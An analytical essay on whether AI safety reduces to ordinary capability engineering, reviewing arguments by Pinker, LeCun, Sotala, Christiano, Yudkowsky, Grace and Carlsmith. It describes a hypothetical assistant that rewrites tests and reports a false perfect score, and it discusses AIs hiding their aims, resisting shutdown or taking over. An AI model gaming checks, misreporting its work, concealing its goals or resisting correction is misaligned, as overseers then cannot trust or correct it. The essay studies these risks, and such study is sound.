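# Is AI safety a separate problem, or just part of building AI that works?

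## The argument and its premises

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Part of the field deals with the possibility that a very capable system could kill or permanently overpower humanity. Some critics argue that preventing this is not a separate problem. They say it is the same job as building a capable system and getting it to do what its makers want, which engineers are already doing.

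The argument is that an AI will be survivable whether or not its makers succeed in motivating it properly. If they fail, the AI will botch what they ask of it, and a machine too unreliable to finish a task is also too unreliable to conquer the world. If they succeed, it will do what they want, and they don't want to die. "Motivation" here means whatever in a system determines which outcomes it works towards, whether or not the system has feelings. An AI counts as survivable if humanity lives through its creation and use, even if it turns out not to be useful or good.

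This is the reduction argument, so called because it reduces one problem to another. No canonical text states all of it. The four premises below are a reconstruction from different people's claims, and some of those people would reject what the others claim.

### The four premises

1. An AI can endanger humanity only if it reliably achieves hard goals in the world.
2. An AI reliably achieves hard goals only if its makers have succeeded in getting it to pursue what they intend.
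3. An AI that pursues what its makers intend is survivable, since they do not intend to die.
4. Developers work on building and motivating AI anyway, because a product that does not do what customers want does not sell.

Both sides more or less accept Premise 1. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), a report on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of AI disaster, has a chapter arguing that any system capable of hard tasks is approximately consequentialist, which means roughly that it picks its actions for the outcomes they lead to. On that view too, the danger starts with competence. On the other side, the psychologist Steven Pinker points out in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that a would-be conqueror would need to build its own processors, power supply and robots, and that without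 human help it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". The premise doesn't always hold, since a stupid system wired to a missile launcher could do enormous damage by blundering. But the dispute is mostly about machines that take over, and both sides accept the premise for those.

The disagreement is over premise 2. Pinker comes close to asserting it when he writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals is not an add-on that engineers might forget to install, because "it is intelligence". He treats the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions the same way. *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a 2022 column in Quanta Magazine, links understanding intent to intelligence more loosely, saying that getting machines to understand the intent behind an instruction requires understanding intelligence itself. Both remarks are mainly about understanding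 or weighing what people want, while premise 2 is about the further step of pursuing it.

*Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (Kaj Sotala, 2015) comes closest to a written statement of the reduction, though Sotala was conceding only part of it. He had previously argued, on MIRI's side, that human values are extremely hard to get into a machine. In this paper he granted that "human happiness" is complicated and context-sensitive only in the way that most concepts are, so the difficulty of getting an AI to understand human values is a special case of the difficulty of getting AI right. He thought that if the people who warn of danger claimed nothing more, there would be nothing to disagree about. He then separated two theses that earlier writing had treated as one. The Indifference Thesis holds that an AI can do harm without being hostile, by not caring about some of the things people care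 about. The Difficulty Thesis holds that getting an AI to care in the right way is so hard that people may fail even with strong precautions. Sotala expected most people to accept the Indifference Thesis, but he defended only a weak form of the Difficulty Thesis, that human values are harder to learn and internalize than most other concepts. A capable machine will understand human values in any case, so whatever is special about safety must lie in getting the machine to internalize them.

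The blogger dynomight argues fairly explicitly for premise 3, saying that a safe AI must know what people want, want to do it, and succeed at what it tries. Dynomight thinks the second requirement is the hard part, and that solving it would be "necessary and sufficient-ish" for safety. (Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, calls an AI that meets this requirement "intent aligned", meaning that it is trying to do what its operator wants it to do.) An AI that wants what people want can do without a finished theory of ethics or perfect foresight, as long as it notices when an action is strange or its effects are uncertain, and then holds back and asks.

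That is plausible for values and shakier for consequences, as dynomight admits. If each of an AI's drastic actions is 99.999 per cent safe and it takes a hundred of them a day, the expected wait for a calamity is a thousand days, or less than three years. The proposed remedy is to apply the safety standard to the whole set of actions rather than to each one. Premise 3 therefore requires the AI to have some skill at recognising what it doesn't know, as well as good intentions. The blogger puts the chance that the argument is correct at about 35 per cent, and the chance that it fails but its conclusion is true at a further 25 per cent. But dynomight rejects the reduction as a whole, and denies premise 2 in the same post. An AI could know what people want and succeed at everything it tries, and it would be no easier to make it want what they want.

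Premise 4 is a claim about business. At a World Economic Forum panel, the moderator asked Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, how to make sure that the AI people can build is the AI they want. He began by saying that you try to make it work well and reliably. An earlier, smaller example from ordinary computing is DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", the command on an old Symbolics Lisp Machine that opens the Quanta column. A user who got an error could type it, and the computer would guess, often correctly, what the user had been trying to do. People have reason to build such a feature even if they don't fear machines, because a computer that guesses the user's meaning is a better computer.

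### What follows from which premise

The logic is easier to check with the premises written as conditionals, where D means "this AI can endanger humanity", C means "it reliably achieves hard goals", I means "it pursues what its makers intend" and S means "humanity survives it". Premise 1 is D → C, premise 2 is C → I, and premise 3 is I → S. Together they give D → S, which means that humanity survives any AI that can endanger it. Humanity trivially survives an AI without that power. The conclusion that survival is no extra problem therefore uses premises 1 to 3 but not premise 4.

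Taken at face value, the chain of three conditionals proves more than its defenders usually claim. If all three hold without exception, humanity will survive AI without doing any work to ensure it. Engineers' work affects only how good the product is, and doing it badly would produce a useless machine without endangering humanity's survival.

Some critics also conclude that no special safety concern, research or oversight is needed (the redundancy claim). If premise 2 has no exceptions, this claim also follows from premises 1 to 3, and it would not matter whether companies were careful. If premise 2 is only generally true, somebody has to motivate the AI properly and catch the exceptions, and according to premise 4, companies will do this for the sake of sales. Even then, the claim needs a further assumption that this work will be enough and will be done in time, because a company can sincerely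 want a reliable product and still stop testing it on the day it ships.

One can consistently accept the reduction, or most of it, and reject redundancy, because an ordinary problem can still need people assigned to it. Sotala ended his essay thinking that safe AI might be "only" a very difficult technical problem that cautious people would probably solve, and he still wanted some of the best minds available to work on it.

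### The strong and the practical version

A small example helps distinguish the readings of premise 2. A company sells software and scores each release by how many of 1,000 automated tests it passes. The current release passes 820. A manager tells an AI assistant, which can edit the company's files, to raise the score.

The assistant may repair faults in the product, so that 950 tests pass. It may make changes that help nothing and leave the score at 820. Or it may rewrite the tests so that they pass whatever the product does, and report 1,000 out of 1,000. The dilemma covers the repair, which is successful and safe, and the useless changes, which are unsuccessful and harmless. It does not obviously cover the tampering. The manager did not get what she meant, but the assistant was capable enough to work out how the company computes the score, find the right files and change them without breaking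 anything.

On the strong version of the reduction argument, premise 2 is a necessary truth, meaning that a badly motivated AI could not become capable. Anyone who holds this has to explain away the tampering. One reply is that the company wanted better software, so an assistant that leaves the product as faulty as before is not capable. That is a fair description of what customers pay for, but it makes premise 2 true by including the makers' wishes in the definition of "capable". Premise 1 then no longer holds, because a system's danger depends on what it can bring about, whoever chose the goal. The argument has to use "capable" in the same sense throughout. If capability means what a system can achieve when directed at a goal, no matter whose, the tampering assistant is quite capable, and the strong version has to show that such a system could never achieve very much. The other reply tries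 to show this by treating the tampering as a sign of confusion about what people mean, and holding that a machine so confused would fail at everything else.

The practical version weakens premise 2 to the claim that the work that makes AI useful usually makes it safe too, and that when it doesn't, the fault shows in time for someone to fix it. On this view, the tampering is an ordinary defect. The manager sees a perfect score, becomes suspicious and complains, and the supplier trains the next version not to tamper. How well this works depends on how visible the fault is. If the assistant had quietly rewritten forty tests and reported 860, the result would have looked like a decent week's work.

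Pinker holds something like both versions. He argues for the strong one when he claims that weighing goals is intelligence, and when he calls the standard disaster stories "self-refuting" because they require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains and foolish enough to make elementary errors of understanding. Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, went further and called such stories logically incoherent. In the paragraph after he calls the stories self-refuting, Pinker switches to the practical version, that AI is like any other technology, which engineers develop step by step, test before use, and keep adjusting "for efficacy and safety". The two versions are hard to reconcile in his essay, because he also insists, against people who expect clever machines to crave power, that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". If so, a clever machine could have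 a bad goal as easily as a good one, and only the practical version remains.

LeCun is the best-known holder of the practical version. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he compared the fear that a superintelligence will escape on the day someone turns it on to a fear, in 1960, that engineers would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on it untested. Airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, and in his view AI will too. In *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he grants that slight errors along the way may hurt some people, as cars and aircraft have, but denies that they will wipe out humanity. He told TIME that safety was a complicated engineering problem that nobody had begun to solve, since nobody had a good design for a superintelligent system. He seems to accept that safety needs special effort, but he rejects the idea that this effort differs in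 kind from the rest of engineering.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose took a related position about current methods in an essay arguing that AI is easy to control. The reply *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* shows that the redundancy claim gains little even if they are right. It opens by arguing that an easy technical solution would still leave good reasons to worry about a takeover, including competition between developers and their failure to coordinate. This objection disputes premise 4, not premise 2.

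### From written goals to trained models

The argument took shape in debates about a kind of AI that nobody has built. Bill Hibbard wrote about superintelligence in 2001, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of MIRI, objected that an AI hard-wired to value smiling faces might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. Hibbard answered in 2006 that a machine clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a picture from a face. The same dispute recurred with other examples. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro predicted that goal-driven systems would resist shutdown and grab resources unless their designers took special precautions. In a 2012 *New Yorker* piece, Gary Marcus imagined a computer that maximizes human pleasure by putting everyone on a dopamine drip, and a 2013 MIRI text described people rewired to be happiest sitting in jars. Loosemore collected these cases in 2014 to attack them all at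 once.

In nearly all of these examples, a programmer writes the machine's goal as a sentence or a formula, and a separate, very powerful planner carries it out. The smiling faces example is a mixed case, since a trained network was to recognise the smiles but the programmer still fixed the target by hand. Loosemore complained, in part, that his opponents took this architecture for granted. A year later, Sotala was already struck by a different kind of system. A learning algorithm that only had to judge whether English sentences were valid would, as a side effect, build an internal picture of many of the world's regularities. If so, a machine might learn the complexity of human concepts without anyone writing it down.

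In 2019, Pinker could still describe AI systems as idiot savants, confined to narrow problems and incapable of stepwise or abstract reasoning. Language models have since made that description obsolete. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people on both sides began to apply the old argument to these models.

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turn an input text into an output. Its developers set the weights by training the network in several stages, the longest of which is usually pretraining. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text and predicts, at each point, the next token (a word or a piece of a word). If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss at that point is −log *p*, so the loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. After each batch of text, an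 algorithm shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Nobody programs facts or rules into the network. But text is about the world, and as dynomight remarks, predicting it well requires a model of the world, of which human values are one not especially complicated part.

Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge and much of its skill, but a pretrained model just continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions like it. To turn the model into an assistant, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller, carefully chosen set of examples. These are typically conversations in which an assistant answers well or declines to help with something harmful.

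In reinforcement learning, which usually comes next, the model produces outputs, some procedure gives each a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The developers adjust the weights to raise the average of *r*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is a request, *y* is the model's response and *r* is the reward. The scores may come from people who compare pairs of responses or, more often, from a second network that has learned to predict such comparisons. For mathematics and programming, they can come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Training uses reward to change the weights, but it does not follow that the finished model wants reward or knows that there was any. This stage shapes the model's manners, but practice against automatic checks also makes models much better at long problems, so capability and motivation change together under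 the same scores.

The company with the 1,000 tests shows what can go wrong. Suppose developers train an assistant on similar tasks and reward it for the number of tests passed. If all 1,000 pass, the assistant earns the same reward whether it fixed the code or rewrote the test file. Training will strengthen whichever approach the model happens to find, unless the developers protect the test files or have someone read the changes.

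When goals were written by hand, the dispute was about whether a superb planner would misread its instructions, and critics made the strong point that a machine that understood so little would hardly be superb. A trained model has no hand-written goal to misread. It acquires much of its understanding of what people mean in pretraining, before anyone has tried to make it helpful. Premise 2 then becomes the claim that the training process that produces ability also produces the intended motivation. This claim has some support, because the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that make a model saleable also make it follow instructions, so premise 4 describes the industry's daily practice. But a model already has a great deal of ability before developers begin to work on its motivation, and reward can reflect only what the scoring procedure can detect.

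LeCun's optimism supports premise 2 less than one might expect. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that are controllable and safe "by design", and contrasted them with language models, whose safety depends on fine-tuning. He told TIME that a safe machine would have hard-wired objectives and be unable to produce an output that broke them. He thought writing those objectives would be somewhat like writing laws for people. His proposal still relies on people writing goals by hand, and the machine it describes does not yet exist.

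## What survival requires and what obedience requires

Premise 3 is that people would survive an AI that pursues what its makers intend. They might not, even though the premise seems obvious given that hardly anyone who builds an AI wants to die. People might also survive an AI that pursues something its makers didn't intend.

### Four properties

Capability is what a system can achieve towards any goal someone might choose, and it comes in degrees. We can't infer from a system's capability how it will behave when nobody is directing it.

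On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained that intent alignment concerns only what an AI is trying to do. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its owner likes them, but the owner prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to get what the owner wanted. An aligned assistant can also misread an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. Knowing more would make it more competent without making it more aligned. It might even build a second, unaligned AI while sincerely trying to build an aligned one.

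That last possibility means that premise 3 has exceptions. An AI that makes this mistake is trying to do what its makers intend, but it may kill them anyway. Christiano thinks such exceptions are rare because avoiding the worst outcomes takes very little understanding. A helpful AI has to know that people don't want it to kill them or take everything they own, and it is hard to imagine a system capable enough to be dangerous that doesn't know this. It could still cause a catastrophe by mistake, but not by working against people.

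Other researchers define alignment more broadly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI on human feedback, sets the goal of building agents that understand their user's intentions and robustly achieve them. By that standard, the assistant who comes home with apples fails. The broad definition makes premise 3 easier to defend, because an AI that robustly achieves everything its makers intend will also achieve their intention to stay alive. But it makes premise 2 harder to defend, because any AI good at hard tasks would also have to carry out all of its makers' intentions, including the ones they never thought to mention. On the narrow definition, premise 2 claims less, but premise 3 has to allow for honest mistakes. The argument can use either definition if it uses the same one in both premises. The narrow one fits their wording better, since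 they are about what an AI pursues.

Christiano himself calls the narrow definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a trained network, and the objective that developers trained it on doesn't settle the question. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but very few people try to maximize it.

Survivability requires only that humanity come through alive. *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's essay on the website of MIRI, best shows how low that standard is. Although he is among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, he would accept a powerful AI that carried out one enormous and useful engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for a proof of safety or a machine that shares human values exactly. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he writes. He thinks existing techniques won't achieve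 even that.

A beneficial AI leaves people in general better off than they would have been without it. This is a much higher standard than survivability, because humanity could survive an AI and still be poor, idle, or no longer in charge of anything. Many of the best-known arguments about AI values concern how good the future will be, but writers on both sides often use them as if they were about whether humanity will survive.

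### Safe and useless

An inert machine is survivable without being aligned with anybody. Yudkowsky's example is a sponge, which he describes in the MIRI essay as very passively safe. The reduction argument is consistent with this case because it claims that aligned machines are survivable and doesn't depend on the converse.

But it matters whether "survivable" describes one machine or the whole arrival of the technology. Yudkowsky uses the sponge to argue that owning one doesn't stop another laboratory from building something dangerous. He guesses that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. For him, success means aligning an AI that can do something big enough to stop the others. His stock example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the processors on which developers train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it as a mild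 overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be.

An engineer may object that there are options between a sponge and a machine that burns every GPU on Earth. A developer can break a large job into small ones (plan the factory, order the equipment, check today's construction against the drawings), let an AI do each piece it has shown it can do, and block it from the others. People on Yudkowsky's side tend to agree that a sensible developer would work this way, but they worry that someone else will skip the precautions because the unrestricted system is faster.

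A defender of the strong version of the reduction can reply to this too that, if premise 2 has no exceptions, any powerful machine the careless developer builds will also be well motivated. A defender of the practical version can't say that. If safety comes from work that developers usually do, humanity's survival depends on the least careful developer whose machine is powerful enough to threaten it, and one laboratory's harmless product doesn't protect people from another's dangerous one.

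Giving AI good motives is also only one way humanity might survive. Svarc, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, discusses a paper that sets out several "survival stories". In one, AI systems spare humanity because their goals prevent them from destroying it. The paper treats this story separately from the others, with its own difficulties. A person can therefore be pessimistic about giving AI good motives but still fairly hopeful that humanity will survive.

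### Obedient and lethal

The problem cases for premise 3 are those where an AI does what someone wants and people die. In the simplest, a malicious owner asks an AI to help him make and spread a lethal pathogen, and the AI tries hard because it is intent aligned with him. Premise 3 is that the makers "do not intend to die", which may well be true of him. He may have a vaccine or a bunker, or he may just not have thought very far ahead. But humanity needs him not to intend *others* to die, and the premise doesn't cover that.

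It also matters whose intentions count. Premise 3 refers to an AI's makers, while Christiano's definition refers to its operator, the person it is working for. When a company sells access to a model, these are different people. If the model does what its user wants, it will help a malicious user. If it does what the company wants, it will sometimes have to refuse the user. Developers do train their assistants to decline some requests, deliberately making them disobey the customer. These refusals protect people only as long as the company means well and nobody steals the model or trains the refusals away.

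Misuse reverses the usual relation between good engineering and safety. Making an AI more obedient helps prevent accidents, which happen when it fails to do what someone wanted. But when the user is a poisoner, the AI causes harm by doing what he wants, so every improvement in its reliability makes him more dangerous.

Rival owners of AI can endanger each other even if none of them is malicious. Suppose two hostile countries each put an AI in charge of their missile defences. Each government orders its AI to strike back within a minute of an apparent attack, because waiting for a person to confirm it could mean losing the war. If each system has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any year, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty years is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. (The numbers are invented, but any small yearly risk adds up in the same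 way.) Both AIs follow their orders, and the governments give those dangerous orders, despite wanting to survive, because each fears the other. Better motivation in either AI wouldn't remove that fear.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer briefly mentions malicious instruction and competition among the ways an AI might come to release an organism that kills everyone. He points out that such an AI wouldn't have to surpass people in everything. It might be much faster than people, or much better at engineering, but still understand the world less well in some respects. So these dangers could arrive before superintelligence does.

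### Instructions nobody understood

Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is mainly interested in a different failure, in which the AI obeys and nobody involved wishes anyone harm. Chlorofluorocarbons are one small historical example. The chemists who introduced them around 1930 wanted a refrigerant that wouldn't burn or poison people, and they got one, but nobody knew for decades that it was destroying the ozone layer. An AI that had carried out the same request perfectly would have produced the same result.

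Conitzer thinks a superintelligence would pose a deeper problem than ignorance of side effects. It would have options that no human has thought of and that human concepts fit poorly. He can't give an example, because any option he could describe would be one a human had thought of. Instead, he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with the ants' wishes, and he writes a series of short memoirs by those humans.

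In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the ant colony and spear anteaters. They are happy in their work and never develop a theory of infectious disease, so they don't know what to do when a disease starts killing the ants. In the next memoir, the humans have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters. They end up covering the land with anteater farms so they can release anteaters beside the colonies and kill them, sometimes after a slight delay. The ants can't object because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

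The later memoirs try various restrictions on what humans may do. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is but can't explain a fungus to them. Humans who may take only actions that an ant would recognise can lead infected ants away from the colony but can't give them an antifungal drug. If humans must treat the anthill as sacred but may change everything else, they fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it. The series ends with a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, whose members can't agree on what ants would want if they understood physics. They decide, amid some controversy, to send a few ants away at close to the speed of light so that those ants can watch other colonies develop faster.

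Though funny, the paper makes a serious point about dynomight's idea that a well-meaning AI can hold back and ask when an action is strange. An ant can't understand a person's question. If a superintelligence were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, asking would accomplish nothing, and a conscientious machine would have to hold back or guess. Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is somewhat more hopeful. He agrees that a world transformed by AI will force people to extend their concepts to unfamiliar situations, but he expects them to want AI's help, which assumes they can still understand that help.

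The ant memoirs are weaker evidence against premise 3 than they may seem, because most of them describe AI that is disappointing but survivable. Colonies collapse in several of them, but from a disease that the humans failed to cure, so the ants are no worse off than they would have been alone. The anteater farms are worse for the ants than having no humans at all, but those humans are working for their own satisfaction, and Christiano wouldn't call them aligned. The members of the Council do try to do what ants want, and the colonies survive their efforts. Conitzer's argument is therefore strongest against the claim that an obedient superintelligence would be *beneficial*. Against the claim that it would be survivable, the argument shows only that when nobody can evaluate the options, nobody can rule out that a well-meant one is fatal.

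Conitzer's argument also depends on AI being far more intelligent than people. He considers whether AI might instead be only somewhat smarter, so that people could still give useful input with effort and help. He doubts it, partly because humans evolved so recently that it would be odd if they were already near the limit of intelligence. But he suspects that many alignment researchers have this less capable AI in mind, whether or not they realise it, and he thinks their work may be important for it.

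### The repair and its price

A defender can respond to all these cases by narrowing the argument. The defender may say it was always meant for the situation that people who warn of AI takeover describe, in which well-meaning engineers accidentally build a machine that kills everyone. On this view, murder and war are old problems that nobody expects a theory of software reliability to solve.

This repair is fair, and the argument remains valid with a weaker conclusion. In the notation used earlier, premise 3 was I → S, meaning that if an AI pursues what its makers intend, humanity survives. Let W mean that the people directing powerful AIs wish humanity well, K that they understand well enough what they are asking for, and N that they aren't using their AIs against one another. The repaired premise is (I ∧ W ∧ K ∧ N) → S. Together with premises 1 and 2, it yields (D ∧ W ∧ K ∧ N) → S, meaning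 that humanity survives a dangerous AI if those three conditions also hold.

The repaired argument assumes W, K and N, but building and motivating the AI does not bring them about, so someone has to do that separately. Keeping a model away from people who would misuse it takes security, screening and perhaps laws, and keeping rivals from giving hair-trigger orders takes diplomacy. The repaired argument may still show that accidental takeover is no separate problem, but it can't support the redundancy claim, because part of the case for special oversight concerns the situations the argument sets aside. Premise 4 can't fill this gap, because customers pay for a product that does what they want, even if they want something terrible.

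Condition K raises another problem. Premise 3 was attractive because wanting to live is easy and nearly universal. Understanding the consequences of what one asks for is neither easy nor nearly universal, and it gets harder as the AI becomes able to do more. A defender might answer that a good AI will work out the consequences for its makers and warn them. The premise would then require an AI with good judgement as well as good intentions, which is closer to the broad definition of alignment.

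The repaired version is still worth examining, because the older dispute was about accidents. The rest of the evidence on premise 3 is about a well-meaning maker whose AI has *nearly* the right motivation.

### How exact the motivation must be

No training process will give an AI precisely the motives its makers intended. If a small error in those motives is enough to kill everyone, "pursues what its makers intend" in premise 3 has to mean "pursues exactly what they intend", and ordinary commercial work is unlikely to produce such an AI. If small errors are tolerable, the premise is much easier to satisfy.

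The classic argument for exactness is Yudkowsky's 2009 claim that human value is fragile. He thought people care about many things and that leaving just one out of a powerful AI's goals could make the future worthless. His best-known example is boredom. An AI that had learned everything about human values except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it for ever. He has compared this to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which doesn't reach a person who is 90 per cent similar to him.

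Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds this use of the word "fragile" peculiar. The argument shows that value doesn't survive losing one of its components entirely, which is weak evidence about small errors spread over all of them. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, but image generators trained on photographs don't leave out noses. Grace looked through a website of generated faces and found almost no blatantly abnormal ones. A person who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose. She suspects that writing values down was closer to the plan in 2009, and that people remembered the conclusion after the method had changed.

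A toy calculation supports her distinction. Suppose a good future needs pleasure *p* and novelty *n*, which compete for the same resources, so that *p* + *n* = 1, and suppose its value is √(*pn*). The best possible future splits the resources equally and has a value of 0.5. An AI that maximizes only pleasure sets *p* = 1 and *n* = 0, which gives a value of zero. An AI that has learned both ingredients but got the weights slightly wrong might maximize *p*^0.55 × *n*^0.45. It would choose *p* = 0.55 and *n* = 0.45, which gives a value of about 0.497, a loss of half a per cent. Both AIs optimize as hard as they can, so the first does far worse because it leaves out an ingredient.

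The calculation assumes, in Grace's favor, that the second AI has the right list of ingredients, but training might not give it that list. If every example the AI learned from happened to contain plenty of novelty, we couldn't tell from the examples whether it cared about novelty or only about things that usually come with it.

Grace argues that the distance, *d*, between the values an AI acquires and the human values it was supposed to learn doesn't have to be zero. People's values differ even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went, so "human values" is a region rather than a single point. Leaving the future to an AI inside that region would be no worse, on average, than leaving it to some other person. The values in a further region around it are bad but manageable, since most cruel people behave tolerably when it is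 in their interest. She concedes that this second region probably shrinks as the AI becomes more capable, and that even a tiny error in some directions may be disastrous.

It is uncertain whether *d* will be small enough. Limited training data makes it larger, though more data reduces it. Grace is more worried that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want. Its real values could be almost anything, which would make *d* far too large. She says her optimism depends on avoiding this. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) go through her essay point by point and argue that existing work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the case for risk avoids them.

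The comparison with faces also has a weakness. A generator that produces typical faces is imitating its data, while the fragility argument is about an AI that searches for the outcome it ranks highest, which may look nothing like the data. Elsewhere in her essay, Grace partly answers this by questioning whether useful AI will search like that at all. An AI might plan and forecast like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, without any tendency to seize the world's resources for Walmart's sake. She adds that if all-out maximizers tend to wreck what their users care about, users will have a reason to buy something milder. This applies the practical version's idea that the market favours safety to how hard a machine pursues its goals.

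Yudkowsky has moved away from the near-miss scenario. In a later remark about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, he said that the book doesn't rely heavily on the old fragility thesis because current technology is too crude to produce a near miss. He expects an AI whose values look roughly right on its training examples, but the outcomes it would most prefer are entirely different from what people want. The fragility thesis was about whether the future would be worth anything, not whether humanity would survive. The MIRI essay adds the argument for extinction, which is that an AI indifferent to people has uses for the atoms they are made of. An AI that cared somewhat about keeping people alive, but was wrong about nearly everything else, might pass Yudkowsky's test of leaving survivors and still create a future he would hate.

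### Carlsmith on strange motives

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) is the fullest treatment of how much error is tolerable. Carlsmith published it shortly before starting a job at the AI company Anthropic, and says that he speaks only for himself. The essay is largely a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. As Carlsmith reconstructs their argument, current methods produce AIs driven by a tangle of alien impulses that happened to earn high reward in training. The world such an AI most wants would have no value to humans, and a superintelligent AI will be able to take over and create that world.

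Carlsmith finds it plausible that today's systems have alien motives, and he accepts for the sake of argument that slightly wrong long-term goals, pursued hard enough, lead to a worthless world. But he argues that nobody needs to build an AI that people would be happy to see optimise the whole future. Yudkowsky calls such an AI a "sovereign", and its values would have to be exactly right. Carlsmith thinks it would seize power even then, because an AI with perfect values and an easy path to control would see little reason to leave quarrelling humans in charge. He wants AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to go rogue, for example by resisting shutdown or taking over. Such AI is usually called "corrigible".

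The motives that matter for corrigibility apply to actions more than to outcomes. A person with a firm rule against lying will refuse to lie today even if that means he'll tell five lies next week, because he judges each statement separately and isn't trying to minimise the total number of lies. In the same way, an instruction-following AI would reject any action that didn't follow its instructions, even when obeying now meant that someone would switch it off.

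Carlsmith thinks that such motives can be somewhat wrong without being deadly. He imagines an AI that stays safe partly because it cares about honesty, and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some odd cases. The second AI is dangerous only if those cases include the ones where it has a chance to seize power. Two honest people probably also disagree about some bizarre hypotheticals, and one can still trust both of them with money.

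Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. An image classifier needs only a rough match with the human concept to label new photographs correctly, even if carefully designed images can fool it when they wouldn't fool a person. Finding the most catlike image possible requires a much closer match, because the search will find any flaws in the concept. An AI with a long-term goal does this kind of search when it looks for the world that scores highest. A rule against going rogue ought to work more like a filter, which removes bad options and lets other criteria decide among the rest. He says he has seen arguments, though not very well developed ones, that value is fragile, but no comparable argument that corrigibility is.

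This considerably strengthens the case for premise 3. If this is right, a maker only has to convey a disposition to follow instructions and leave certain things alone, rather than everything humans care about, and a rough version of that disposition may be enough.

But the disposition has to hold up against the AI's other aims. People will want some AIs to pursue ambitious long-term results, such as making a lot of money over ten years. That aim can conflict with obeying the law, and the AI has to care about both. Carlsmith discusses two ways this can fail. The AI may find a route to power that the rule doesn't cover, as when an AI that won't lie takes over by other means. Or the AI may give the rule too little weight and break it when enough is at stake. Making the rule absolute would create another problem, since an AI that treats any risk of a violation as unacceptable may be too timid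 to do anything useful.

How strong the rule must be depends on what the AI could gain by breaking it. Carlsmith says the temptation depends on how satisfied the AI is with its best obedient option, how averse it is to the means of going rogue, how much it fears failing and how much it wants the power. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares consider little besides the desire for power, because they picture an AI so dominant that taking over has no downside for it. A machine of intermediate ability, which people can still restrict and watch, could really fail, so a modest aversion might be enough to keep it obedient. He hopes to use such machines to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

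Carlsmith points to the models of late 2025 as evidence. They followed instructions fairly well in situations unlike their training, and when they did deceive people or resist shutdown, it was mostly for reasons a human could recognise, such as finishing the task. He complains that pessimists count every incident of strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many uneventful conversations as evidence that it is easy. That complaint seems right, but in those conversations the model had no real chance to seize power. Its good behaviour might not predict what it would do if it had one, especially if it were deliberately hiding its aims, and Carlsmith says he is very worried about that possibility.

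He wrote his essay in reply to people who think that imperfect motives guarantee disaster, but he doesn't offer it as reassurance. He calls the situation "extremely scary" if current methods produce strange motives by default, and says that people should try very hard to avoid betting on machines with such motives. An image classifier that handles unfamiliar cats as well as today's do is good enough to sell, but he thinks a machine that could destroy the world should meet a radically higher standard of reliability.

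## Does a capable AI have to want what its makers meant?

People debated the strong version of the reduction argument for years before anyone had a general-purpose system to test it on. The claim is conceptual, so most of their arguments need only a description of a possible machine.

### Smiles and smiley faces

Hibbard proposed in 2001 that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then wire what these machines had learned into much more intelligent machines as their source of reward. Yudkowsky raised his objection about smiley faces in a draft chapter he circulated in June 2006. Hibbard (2006), in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of human expressions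 more accurate than any person, and that a tiny picture wouldn't fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called it a contradiction for an AI to have galactic power and such poor judgement.

He also pressed Yudkowsky to say whether he was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Yudkowsky (2006) chose friendliness. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell the two kinds of smile apart, as could an ordinary neural network, since the pictures consist of different pixels. But telling two things apart is easier than sorting them the way somebody else wants. No picture is tagged as a good example of happiness, so the machine must get that information elsewhere.

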